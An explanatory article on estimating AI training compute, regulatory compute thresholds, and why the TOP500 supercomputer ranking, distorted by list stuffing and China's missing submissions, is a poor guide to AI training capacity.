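# Public indicators of large AI training compute and the gaming of reporting thresholds

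## What is training compute, and how is it related to a computer's speed?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes text, images or other data. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Since 2023, governments have introduced rules that impose duties, such as notifying an authority, on developers whose training compute exceeds a set threshold.

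Developers rarely publish a model's total training compute. Outsiders who want to know who is training very large models therefore look at public evidence about computers, such as the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and at whatever developers must report by law. This causes a good deal of confusion, because the rankings measure speed while most of the laws use total compute.

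### A total and a speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a chip or machine can do that work is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed, so a machine's top speed is a poor guide to how much work it has done.

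Nvidia's H100, a common AI training chip, has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would complete about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. It would need about 3,200 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several rules.

The spelling adds to the confusion, because "FLOPs" often means a total and "FLOPS" a speed, and many people write one for the other. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends "FLOP" for the total for this reason. At full speed, a machine that performs 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three million seconds, or 36 days. Someone who mistook the machine's speed for a total might conclude that it is three million times too small to matter.

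### Counting from the model

One way to calculate training compute requires the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a word or a piece of a word.

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. It needs two calculations per layer, each about as large as the forward one: one finds the correction to the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error signal to the layer before. That adds 4N, for a total of about 6N per token. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the derivation. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation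 that publishes data on AI models and hardware. If a developer trains on the same data twice, those tokens count twice.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another, which takes more computation the longer the text is. The omission is small for a big model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The formula can be further off for small models. For a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, the full count in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) is 57.9 billion FLOP per token, while the formula, which multiplies the number of parameters by six, gives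 48.2 billion.

A much larger error is possible with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time, and its pretraining (the first, general training run) covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters, which are the right ones to use, and 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all of them. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ FLOP, so using the wrong N would move Beam from a third of the threshold to about seven times the threshold.

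Compute for later stages of training has to be calculated differently. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each attempt, another by a reference model, and a full training pass, for a total of about 10N FLOP per generated token instead of the 6N used for pretraining. Beam's main reinforcement-learning campaign used more than twice the chip-time of its pretraining, occupying about 10,500 chips for around four weeks compared with 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. But most of the reinforcement-learning chips were generating attempts, and chip-time spent that way does not convert into FLOP at the same rate as in pretraining.

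### Counting from the hardware

The other way starts from the machine:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It never gets close to 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips across the network, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts large distributed runs at around 30–50%.

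Individual cases vary widely, and some fall below both ranges. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper about filtering training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s. Beam's pretraining averaged 18%. In 2026 The Information reported that xAI had recently been running its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips at about 11%. That figure is uncertain because it comes from one person who had seen an internal memo, but if it is right, the chips were doing no more computation than 140,000 chips running at 40%.

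Both formulas can be applied to Beam. Its 6,144 chips each had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 21.9 days at 18% utilisation comes to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.4 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. Attention probably explains part of the gap, since the formula using parameters and tokens leaves it out and a developer's own utilisation figure may well include it. Erben and colleagues show the same average difference of 1.4 times between the two methods across 23 models.

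The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on its AI law, lets developers use either method, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Both estimates for Beam are well below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the choice of method could determine whether a model closer to the threshold falls above or below it.

Experts disagree about which method to prefer, and I think the disagreement mostly reflects where they stand.

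Epoch AI calculates training compute from the model whenever it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation that the hardware method requires. In its study of what drives the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, who can ask for the logs. The hardware method works for any training technique, and developers don't have to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset.

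### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on H100s, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds. Each chip contributes

0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and dividing 10²⁶ by that gives about 32,500 chips. Their combined peak speed is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim assumed in 2024, and called optimistic, the chips alone would cost some $126 million.

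The number of chips needed depends heavily on utilisation. At 20% the developer needs 65,000 chips, and at 60% fewer than 22,000. The length of the run matters just as much. The same run would need only about 8,000 chips if it lasted a full year, but Erben and colleagues estimate that most leading runs take two to four months and think it unlikely that any will exceed a year.

### Precision

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic less exact but faster, and halving them roughly doubles the operations per second on the same chip. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, but AI training works with far fewer. Developers mostly use 16 bits, though 8 bits is increasingly common and researchers are studying 4 bits.

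One chip therefore has several peak speeds. The table applies the figures in the H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) to the run above. It simplifies by assuming 40% utilisation throughout, though a real run may reach a smaller share of the higher 8-bit peak.

| Precision | Peak of one H100 (FLOP/s) | Peak of 32,500 H100s (FLOP/s) | H100s needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.067 × 10¹⁵ | 0.22 × 10¹⁹ | about 480,000 |
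| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 32,500 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 16,200 |

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed at 16 bits as 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), twice the value in the table. According to a footnote in another copy of Nvidia's datasheet, such figures assume "sparsity", a technique that skips half of the numbers in a regular pattern, and are halved without it. The lower, "dense" figure applies to ordinary training. The H100's dense speed at 8 bits is also 1,979 teraFLOPS, so the number alone doesn't show which speed someone means.

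The utilisation percentage and the peak speed it is multiplied by also have to refer to the same precision. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the work done per second in 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but multiplying the resulting percentage by the 4-bit peak would overstate the total compute.

The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues defend this practice on the grounds that, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. Under this counting method, moving to 8-bit numbers doesn't change a run's total, but it lets a smaller machine reach that total in the same time.

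To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed for dense 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The unit measures capacity at peak speed, not utilisation or what the chips are doing.

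### Thresholds on runs, clusters and chips

A rule can set its threshold on a training run, a cluster or a chip. A run threshold is a total in FLOP. It applies to a model, and the duty falls on the developer, who is often the only party able to calculate the total. A cluster threshold is a speed in FLOP/s. It applies to a group of connected chips and can bind the owner or operator even if nobody trains a large model there. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, contained both run and cluster thresholds. A chip threshold is normally also a speed, but for a single product. It suits export controls, where the authority wants to decide which chips a seller may ship, but it does not limit how many permitted chips a buyer connects.

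Converting between these thresholds requires assuming how long a run lasts, because total compute is speed multiplied by time. In 90 days, the 32,500 chips in the example could complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP or ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster a quarter of that size could complete the larger run in a year, yet it would fall below a cluster threshold based on 90-day runs.

Governments care about total training compute because it gives a rough early indication of what a model will be able to do. Research on "scaling laws" has found that models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows. Heim adds three practical reasons. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally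 end up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Better methods can make up for some of the lost compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The number of chips in a machine, their peak speed and a plausible utilisation set an upper limit on how much training someone could have done in a given period. They do not show how the operator divided the time between training, smaller experiments and inference (running finished models for users), or who the developer was. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so even a machine's location does not establish who uses it. The owner of a machine may not be its user either. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic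 mostly rent their capacity, and that much of Google's is unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere.

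## Does the TOP500 ranking show who can train large AI models?

The TOP500 ranks only computers whose operators have run a standard speed test and sent in the result. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the list began in June 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. The organisers compiled a second list later that year, found the comparison useful, and have published a new one every June and November since. News reports often treat first place as a sign of a country's technological strength.

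The TOP500 ranking is a poor guide to who can train large AI models. Its test uses more precise arithmetic than training needs, which favours machines built for scientific simulation. Participation is also voluntary, and most of the companies with the largest AI machines don't take part.

### What the test measures

The test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), has the computer solve a very large system of n linear equations with n unknowns. The program subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate the unknowns one at a time, then works backwards to find their values. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the rules require 64-bit precision. The operator chooses n, usually as large as the machine's memory allows. The score is the number of operations divided by the time they took.

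Solving a system of 20 million equations, for example, takes about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations. A machine running at 2.2 exaflop/s (2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) would finish in 40 minutes. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes more than 10,000 times as many operations.

TOP500 publishes this score next to the machine's theoretical peak, and the ratio of the two is the machine's utilisation on HPL. For the top five machines on the June 2026 list, it ranged from 51% to 82%. Large AI training runs usually achieve lower utilisation, partly because HPL is a very regular calculation.

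HPL mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is also the main operation in AI training. The important difference is that HPL uses 64-bit precision, while training mostly uses 16-bit. An H100's peak speed is about 15 times higher at 16 bits than at 64 bits, but that ratio varies widely between chips, so no fixed factor converts an HPL score into a training speed.

TOP500 also publishes results for a second test, HPL-MxP ("MxP" stands for "mixed precision"), which uses faster low-precision arithmetic. The machine first does the elimination with fewer bits, which gives an approximate solution. It then puts that solution back into the original equations, calculates how far off it is, and reuses the finished elimination to compute a correction. Repeating the correction makes the answer as accurate as that of an ordinary 64-bit run. The score counts the same number of operations as HPL,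 so a machine that finishes ten times sooner scores ten times higher.

The two tests rank the same machines differently. The scores in the table come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), for the June edition. The last column divides 10²⁶ FLOP by the HPL-MxP score.

| Machine | TOP500 rank, June 2026 | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP at the HPL-MxP rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
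| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 146 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 69 |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 102 |
| Aurora (US) | 4 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 100 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 5 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 146 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 0.442 | 2.0 | 579 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 351 |

CHIE-4, which belongs to the telecoms company SoftBank, uses Nvidia's B200 AI chips. Fugaku, a scientific machine, is more than three times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL. But CHIE-4 is much faster than Fugaku on HPL-MxP, where its score is 24 times its own HPL score.

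HPL-MxP is closer to AI training than HPL is, but it is still a test of solving equations, and its scores are not strictly comparable with each other. For example, the Japanese machine ABCI 3.0 has two scores, 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s. This roughly twofold difference would be expected if the faster run used half as many bits per number, but TOP500 does not explain it.

### LineShine

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026 and stayed there in November. It is the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, about 80% of its theoretical peak, and draws 42.2 megawatts.

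Unlike the four machines ranked behind it, LineShine has no accelerators. Accelerators are specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do nearly all the arithmetic in an AI cluster. LineShine instead uses a Chinese-designed general-purpose processor (CPU), the LX2. Each LX2 has 304 cores, the units that carry out instructions, so the machine's 13,789,440 cores amount to 45,360 processors.

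In 64-bit arithmetic, the LX2 is nearly as fast as Nvidia's H100 AI chip. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives its speed as 60.3 teraflop/s, compared with 67 for the H100. But the LX2 gains much less from lower precision. LineShine came fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its HPL score, and TOP500 attributes the small gain to a lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. JUPITER Booster, which uses Nvidia chips, has the same HPL-MxP score, though its HPL score is less than half of LineShine's.

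Suppose someone used the whole of LineShine for a single training run and kept it at its full HPL-MxP rate throughout:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁷ s ≈ 146 days

That is already longer than most leading runs, which take two to four months. Actual training would almost certainly be slower. At half the rate, the run would take 292 days.

LineShine is still relevant to AI, because even at half its HPL-MxP rate it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Whether anyone could achieve that rate depends on the software for its unusual processor, which the benchmark scores don't measure.

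Specialists also distinguished the ranking from AI capability when Reuters asked them about the result for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the large cloud companies submitted their machines. He suggested that China hoped to persuade the world that US export controls don't work. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, was not surprised by LineShine's speed but was surprised that China had submitted it and wanted the recognition. China had stopped submitting new systems in 2023, according to Reuters.

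LineShine shows that China can build a very fast scientific computer with its own processors, which matters for judging its chip industry even if the machine is not well suited to AI. The lack of advanced AI chips is also informative, though not conclusive. Reuters attributes it to export controls on the tools for making such chips, but the designers may have wanted a machine for scientific work.

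### Eagle and the missing AI machines

Goodrich's claim about the cloud companies can be checked roughly, because one of their AI machines is on the list. Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100s and is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, ranked seventh in both June and November with 0.561 exaflop/s on HPL. TOP500 doesn't list its power use or its number of H100s, but anyone can calculate the number of H100s from the core count.

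The Next Platform explains in *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) that TOP500's core totals include both CPU cores and the equivalent units in GPUs. The type of H100 used in large servers has 132 of these units, so a standard server with eight H100s and two 48-core CPUs counts as 1,152 cores. Eagle's entry has 2,073,600 cores, which is exactly 1,800 such servers, or 14,400 H100s.

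With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, Eagle's 14,400 H100s would complete about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the EU threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 200 days. Eagle is therefore in the same range as LineShine for AI training, although its HPL score is about a quarter of LineShine's.

Each of Eagle's H100s contributes about 39 teraflop/s on HPL. At that rate, a cluster would need about 56,000 H100s to match LineShine. Goodrich's remark implies that the cloud companies have at least five clusters that large or larger. This is plausible given the size of xAI's fleet alone, although its chips may not all have been in one place. Reuters also cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that Colossus, an xAI machine, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025.

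Newer AI chips do not necessarily do better on HPL. The same method of counting cores gives 4,088 B200s for CHIE-4, or 33 teraflop/s per chip on HPL, compared with 39 for each of Eagle's H100s. The B200's 16-bit peak, however, is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than twice that of the H100. How each run was tuned also affects the scores, so the exact difference between 33 and 39 means little. Still, an operator could replace its chips with ones that are much better for AI and hardly move in the ranking.

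HPL-MxP would correct for this if operators submitted results, but many don't. Eagle, for example, was not in the HPL-MxP top ten in June. It would score between 5 and 10 exaflop/s if its H100s matched the rate per chip of ABCI 3.0, which uses H200s with the same arithmetic speed, and that score would have put it in the top six.

Some of the other AI clusters on the list are much smaller, including three that the Russian technology company Yandex built for machine learning. OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) reports that the largest, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and ranked 107th in November. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 19 months to complete 10²⁵ FLOP.

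A system needs little hardware to make the TOP500. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th in June with a core count that corresponds to 64 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days requires around 500 times as many chips. An AI developer with a few hundred H100s could make the list, and one with 32,500 could rank fourth, between Frontier and Aurora. When a large AI cluster is missing from the list, it is because nobody submitted a result for it.

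### The November 2026 list

The 68th edition, published on 16 November 2026, had 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. The first ten places did not change, and the highest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, ranked 12th.

The TOP500 organisers see the industry shifting towards AI "factories" and away from machines that set speed records, towards capacity that can serve many tasks and users, according to the Russian trade publication Открытые системы in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links the low number of new systems to AI data centres absorbing new hardware.

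This explanation is probably partly right, but the number of new entries is weak evidence for it. Turnover had also hit a record low in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020), two years before the release of ChatGPT. Public laboratories replace their machines in cycles that depend on government budgets. The Next Platform counted 45 new systems in November 2025 and gave those cycles as one reason for a weak list. It also noted that new computing capacity had been nearly three times as large a year earlier, when US national laboratories were replacing their machines. Because the list includes only submitted systems, a fall in new entries could also mean that fewer machines were submitted, not that fewer were built.

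Comparing total capacity is more revealing. The 500 machines reached a combined 18.74 exaflop/s on HPL in June, according to TOP500, and OpenNET gives 19.57 exaflop/s for November. For AI chips, the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение cites an Epoch AI estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide (*Оновлення рейтингу TOP500 зафіксувало незмінну першу десятку суперкомп'ютерів та історичний мінімум*, 2026). The estimate probably dates from around the end of 2025, like the ownership figures in the same article, so the total was presumably higher in November 2026.

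These totals are in different units. The TOP500 total is a measured 64-bit speed, while an H100-equivalent is a theoretical 8-bit peak. The 15 million H100-equivalents amount to about 30,000 exaflop/s, or about 1,500 times the TOP500's 19.57 exaflop/s, but most of this apparent difference comes from the units.

Eagle's HPL score gives a rough conversion rate of 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, the whole November list is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or one-thirtieth of the 15 million.

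The factor of 30 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It counts LineShine as equivalent to 56,000 H100s, although LineShine's speed on HPL-MxP matched the 16-bit peak of only 8,000. It undercounts CHIE-4, because that machine's B200s are much better at AI arithmetic than their HPL score suggests. The world's AI chips also would not score 30 times as much as the list on HPL, since many of them, including Google's, are not designed for 64-bit work. Some machines, such as Eagle, are in both totals. Even if the factor were wrong by several times in either direction, the TOP500 would still have only a small share of the world's AI capacity.

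The five largest US cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures in Компьютерное Обозрение. If the world total was 15 million H100-equivalents, they held over 10 million. Only one of their machines, Eagle, is in the TOP500's top ten, and its 14,400 H100s would be little more than a thousandth of their combined capacity.

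### What an entry is good for

The TOP500 has some advantages over most public information about AI clusters. Every score comes from the same test on a working machine, whereas a company that announces a data centre may be describing a plan. Each entry lists the site, manufacturer, processors and network, and often the power use, so outsiders can estimate chip numbers that the operators haven't published. In June, 277 of the 500 machines had accelerators, and 107 of them used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100.

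Thirty-three years of results from one test are also valuable for studying scientific computing. The Next Platform used them to show how far the field has fallen behind its earlier growth trend. If that trend had continued, the largest machine in November 2025 would have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s instead of 2.8. AI systems have grown much faster, and a ranking that included them might show no slowdown.

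A TOP500 entry is good evidence that a machine existed at a named site and ran at the stated speed on the day of the test. If the chips are known, the entry also gives an upper limit on the training compute the machine could have supplied, but the machine may have been used for other work. El Capitan could in principle complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 69 days at its HPL-MxP rate, but the US government uses it to maintain nuclear weapons. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) points out that the country listed in an entry is the one that hosts the machine.

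The scores can also be out of date, because an operator that expands a machine doesn't have to run the test again. For El Capitan, the HPL-MxP table of June 2026 still used an HPL score of 1.742 exaflop/s on 11.0 million cores, while the main list had 1.809 exaflop/s on 11.3 million.

A higher TOP500 rank shows only that, among machines whose operators submitted results, one was faster than another at solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The Associated Press, in *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026), called the top five "the only publicly verified exascale computers in the world". That is true of 64-bit scores, but Eagle's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 14 exaflop/s. For questions about AI, the type and number of chips in an entry are more useful than its rank, and HPL-MxP is the better score where one exists.

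Almost nothing can be inferred about a developer's ability to train large AI models from its absence from the TOP500. The developer may rent its chips, it may own a cluster larger than any in the top ten and have chosen not to submit it, or it may have no large machine. The same caution applies to countries. OpenNET counts 18 Chinese systems in November 2026, down from 30 in June. The minimum score for a place rose by 7% over that period, so older Chinese machines near the bottom may have dropped off. China could have added many AI clusters in the same months without changing that count.

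## How has the choice of what to submit distorted the TOP500?

News reports often compare countries and manufacturers by their number of systems on the TOP500, which depends heavily on what people choose to submit. In June 2021 China had 186 systems on the list and the United States had 123. The American systems were almost twice as fast in total, with 856.8 petaflop/s on HPL against China's 445.3, according to TOP500's *Fugaku Holds Top Spot, Exascale Remains Elusive*. (A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.)

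Some manufacturers and operators have raised their number of listed systems by entering one installation several times, or by testing computers that appear to do ordinary commercial work. Others, most importantly in China, have kept fast machines off the list.

### Entering more systems

Most of the evidence of inflation concerns Lenovo, a Chinese computer manufacturer. In June 2018 it became the largest supplier of TOP500 machines, with 117 of the 500, as Young reported in *Lenovo Data Center Group largest provider of TOP500 supercomputers* (2018). Kirk Skaugen, who ran Lenovo's data centre business, told Digital Terminal that the company had set itself that goal the year before and reached it two years early.

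Lenovo supplied 47 of the 94 new systems on the June 2019 list. *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019), by the server-hardware website ServeTheHome, argued that many of them were sections of web-hosting clusters on which someone had run HPL, and called the practice "list stuffing". Of the new systems, 71 used Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre network, rather than one of the specialised networks common in supercomputers. All 31 systems with 40-gigabit Ethernet came from Lenovo and had the same Intel processor, a model from 2016. ServeTheHome found similar entries from Sugon, another Chinese manufacturer. Hardware doesn't prove what a computer is used for, but it would be odd for so many separate laboratories to buy the same three-year-old processor.

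Such entries are possible because HPL runs acceptably on clusters that would be poor at most scientific work. TOP500's *ZZ6*, for example, describes a Lenovo system installed in 2020 at an anonymous site, "Service Provider T". The system has 2,880 CPUs, no accelerators and 10-gigabit Ethernet. It reached 2.65 petaflop/s, or 48% of its theoretical peak, compared with 51% for Aurora, one of the fastest machines in the world. TOP500 lists at least two more Lenovo systems from the same year at Service Provider T, which ServeTheHome (2021) places in China.

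The most extreme case came in June 2023, when 19 of the 44 new systems were parts of a single cluster that Lenovo had supplied to an unnamed "Software Company" in the United States. A site usually has one to three entries, according to ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023). If the company had made one entry for its AMD processors and one for its Intel processors, the list would have had 27 new systems.

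Those 17 extra entries were enough to affect the comparison between countries. Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* reports that the United States had 150 systems on that list and China had 134, a lead of 16. Without the extra entries, 17 slower machines would have stayed at the bottom of the list, and which country came first would have depended on which countries those machines belonged to.

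The same cluster, though in the United States, made Lenovo the largest vendor and so raised China's standing as a manufacturer. It also hid how few new machines there were. If the software company had submitted only two entries, the June 2023 list would have matched the record low for new machines, set in November 2026.

Adding up speeds avoids most of this problem, because dividing a cluster leaves its total speed about the same. Microsoft's Eagle scored 561 petaflop/s, so ten equal parts would score about 56 petaflop/s each. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the threshold for the top 50 in November 2026 at 55.81 petaflop/s, which each part would just have passed. Microsoft would gain nine entries but lose seventh place. Splitting a machine therefore hurts an operator that wants a high rank but helps a manufacturer that wants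 a high count. Nvidia submitted its own new machine whole in June 2023 and came 14th, though ServeTheHome points out that it could have split the machine into about 20 parts and competed to be the top vendor.

Neither Lenovo nor the TOP500 organisers appear to have answered the criticism publicly. Lenovo (2025) still advertised that it had the largest share of systems on the TOP500. In June 2026, HPE had supplied six of the ten fastest machines and Lenovo had supplied none.

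Lenovo's entries are defensible because they were real computers that passed the same test as everyone else's, and the organisers accepted them. A rule of one entry per site would also merge machines that deserve separate entries, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan and its much smaller sister machine, Tuolumne. The National Center for Atmospheric Research entered the CPU and GPU sections of its Derecho machine separately, which helps anyone studying the hardware.

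The organisers also have a reason to be lenient. At 27 new systems every six months, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. ServeTheHome argues that a crackdown would therefore make the list look less relevant, even though it would make the list more accurate.

### China's missing machines

The number of Chinese systems has fallen by more than 90% since 2019. The figures below come from TOP500 announcements, except for three lists. The June 2023 counts come from Hsiao, the June 2024 counts from insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024), and the November 2026 counts from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

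| List | Systems in China | Systems in the US |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2020 | 212 | 113 |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| June 2024 | 80 | 168 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting. insideHPC says 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* says about 2021, and Reuters says 2023. 2017 is too early, because China's count on the list was still rising in 2019. The other two dates are compatible, because Tom's Hardware is describing the fastest machines and Reuters is describing new systems in general. TOP500 reported no new Chinese machines in either June or November 2024.

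China's own ranking suggests that its fastest machines have been missing from the TOP500 since 2021. The three fastest supercomputers on the Chinese Society of Computer Science's 2024 Top 100 began operating in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Their HPL scores were 125, 208 and 488 petaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. None of the three was on the November 2024 TOP500, where the fastest of them would have ranked fifth. Every Chinese machine on that list was below 100 petaflop/s, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers with no exascale systems*.

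The Top 100 is also incomplete. It lists the owners of those three machines only as "Server Provider", and it includes no exascale machine. It changed very little from 2023 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reported no new systems, while insideHPC reported two small ones, with peaks of 7.9 and 3.2 petaflop/s. insideHPC is probably right, since the combined score of the 100 machines rose by 8 petaflop/s, about what two such additions would produce. When LineShine appeared in 2026, it alone exceeded the list's combined score of 1.406 exaflop/s by more than half, so either China built very quickly in between or the Top 100 had left out a lot of capacity.

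Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that China has exascale machines that are missing from the list. "We know they exist, and research papers have been written about using these systems," he said in 2022, as quoted in Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. He added that their absence altered the historical information in the list. According to Tom's Hardware, he gave more specific estimates in 2023: at least three machines with Chinese-designed hardware, at 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s, and another of 2 exaflop/s with processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

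Nobody has confirmed those figures. The evidence is best for two of the machines. An unnamed source in The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* said that both had completed HPL runs above one exaflop/s in March 2021. If so, China reached that speed more than a year before the American machine Frontier entered the list as its first exascale system in June 2022. Some of the other machines are more doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* reported that experts thought Sugon would have to find new hardware before it could build another of the machines.

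The usual explanation for the silence is that China wanted to avoid further US sanctions. The timing fits, because in April 2021, a month after the reported tests, the US government added the chip designers Phytium and Sunway, and the centres that host their largest machines, to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to them. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reports that a Chinese scientist involved in the work said submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, but the scientist was unnamed and not authorised to speak to the press. insideHPC calls the sanctions explanation a "consensus theory". Many specialists share this inference, but no Chinese authority seems to have confirmed it.

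Sanctions and secrecy cannot explain the whole decline, because old machines also drop off the list as its minimum score rises. Service Provider T's three systems, all close to the minimum, had dropped off by June 2026. The last of them scored 2.65 petaflop/s when the list required 2.66. Entries like these had inflated China's count in the late 2010s, so their removal probably explains part of the later fall. Hsiao also notes that the steepest decline followed the US blacklisting of Inspur, a major Chinese manufacturer, in March 2023. The blacklisting could have reduced the number of machines China built as well as the number it submitted.

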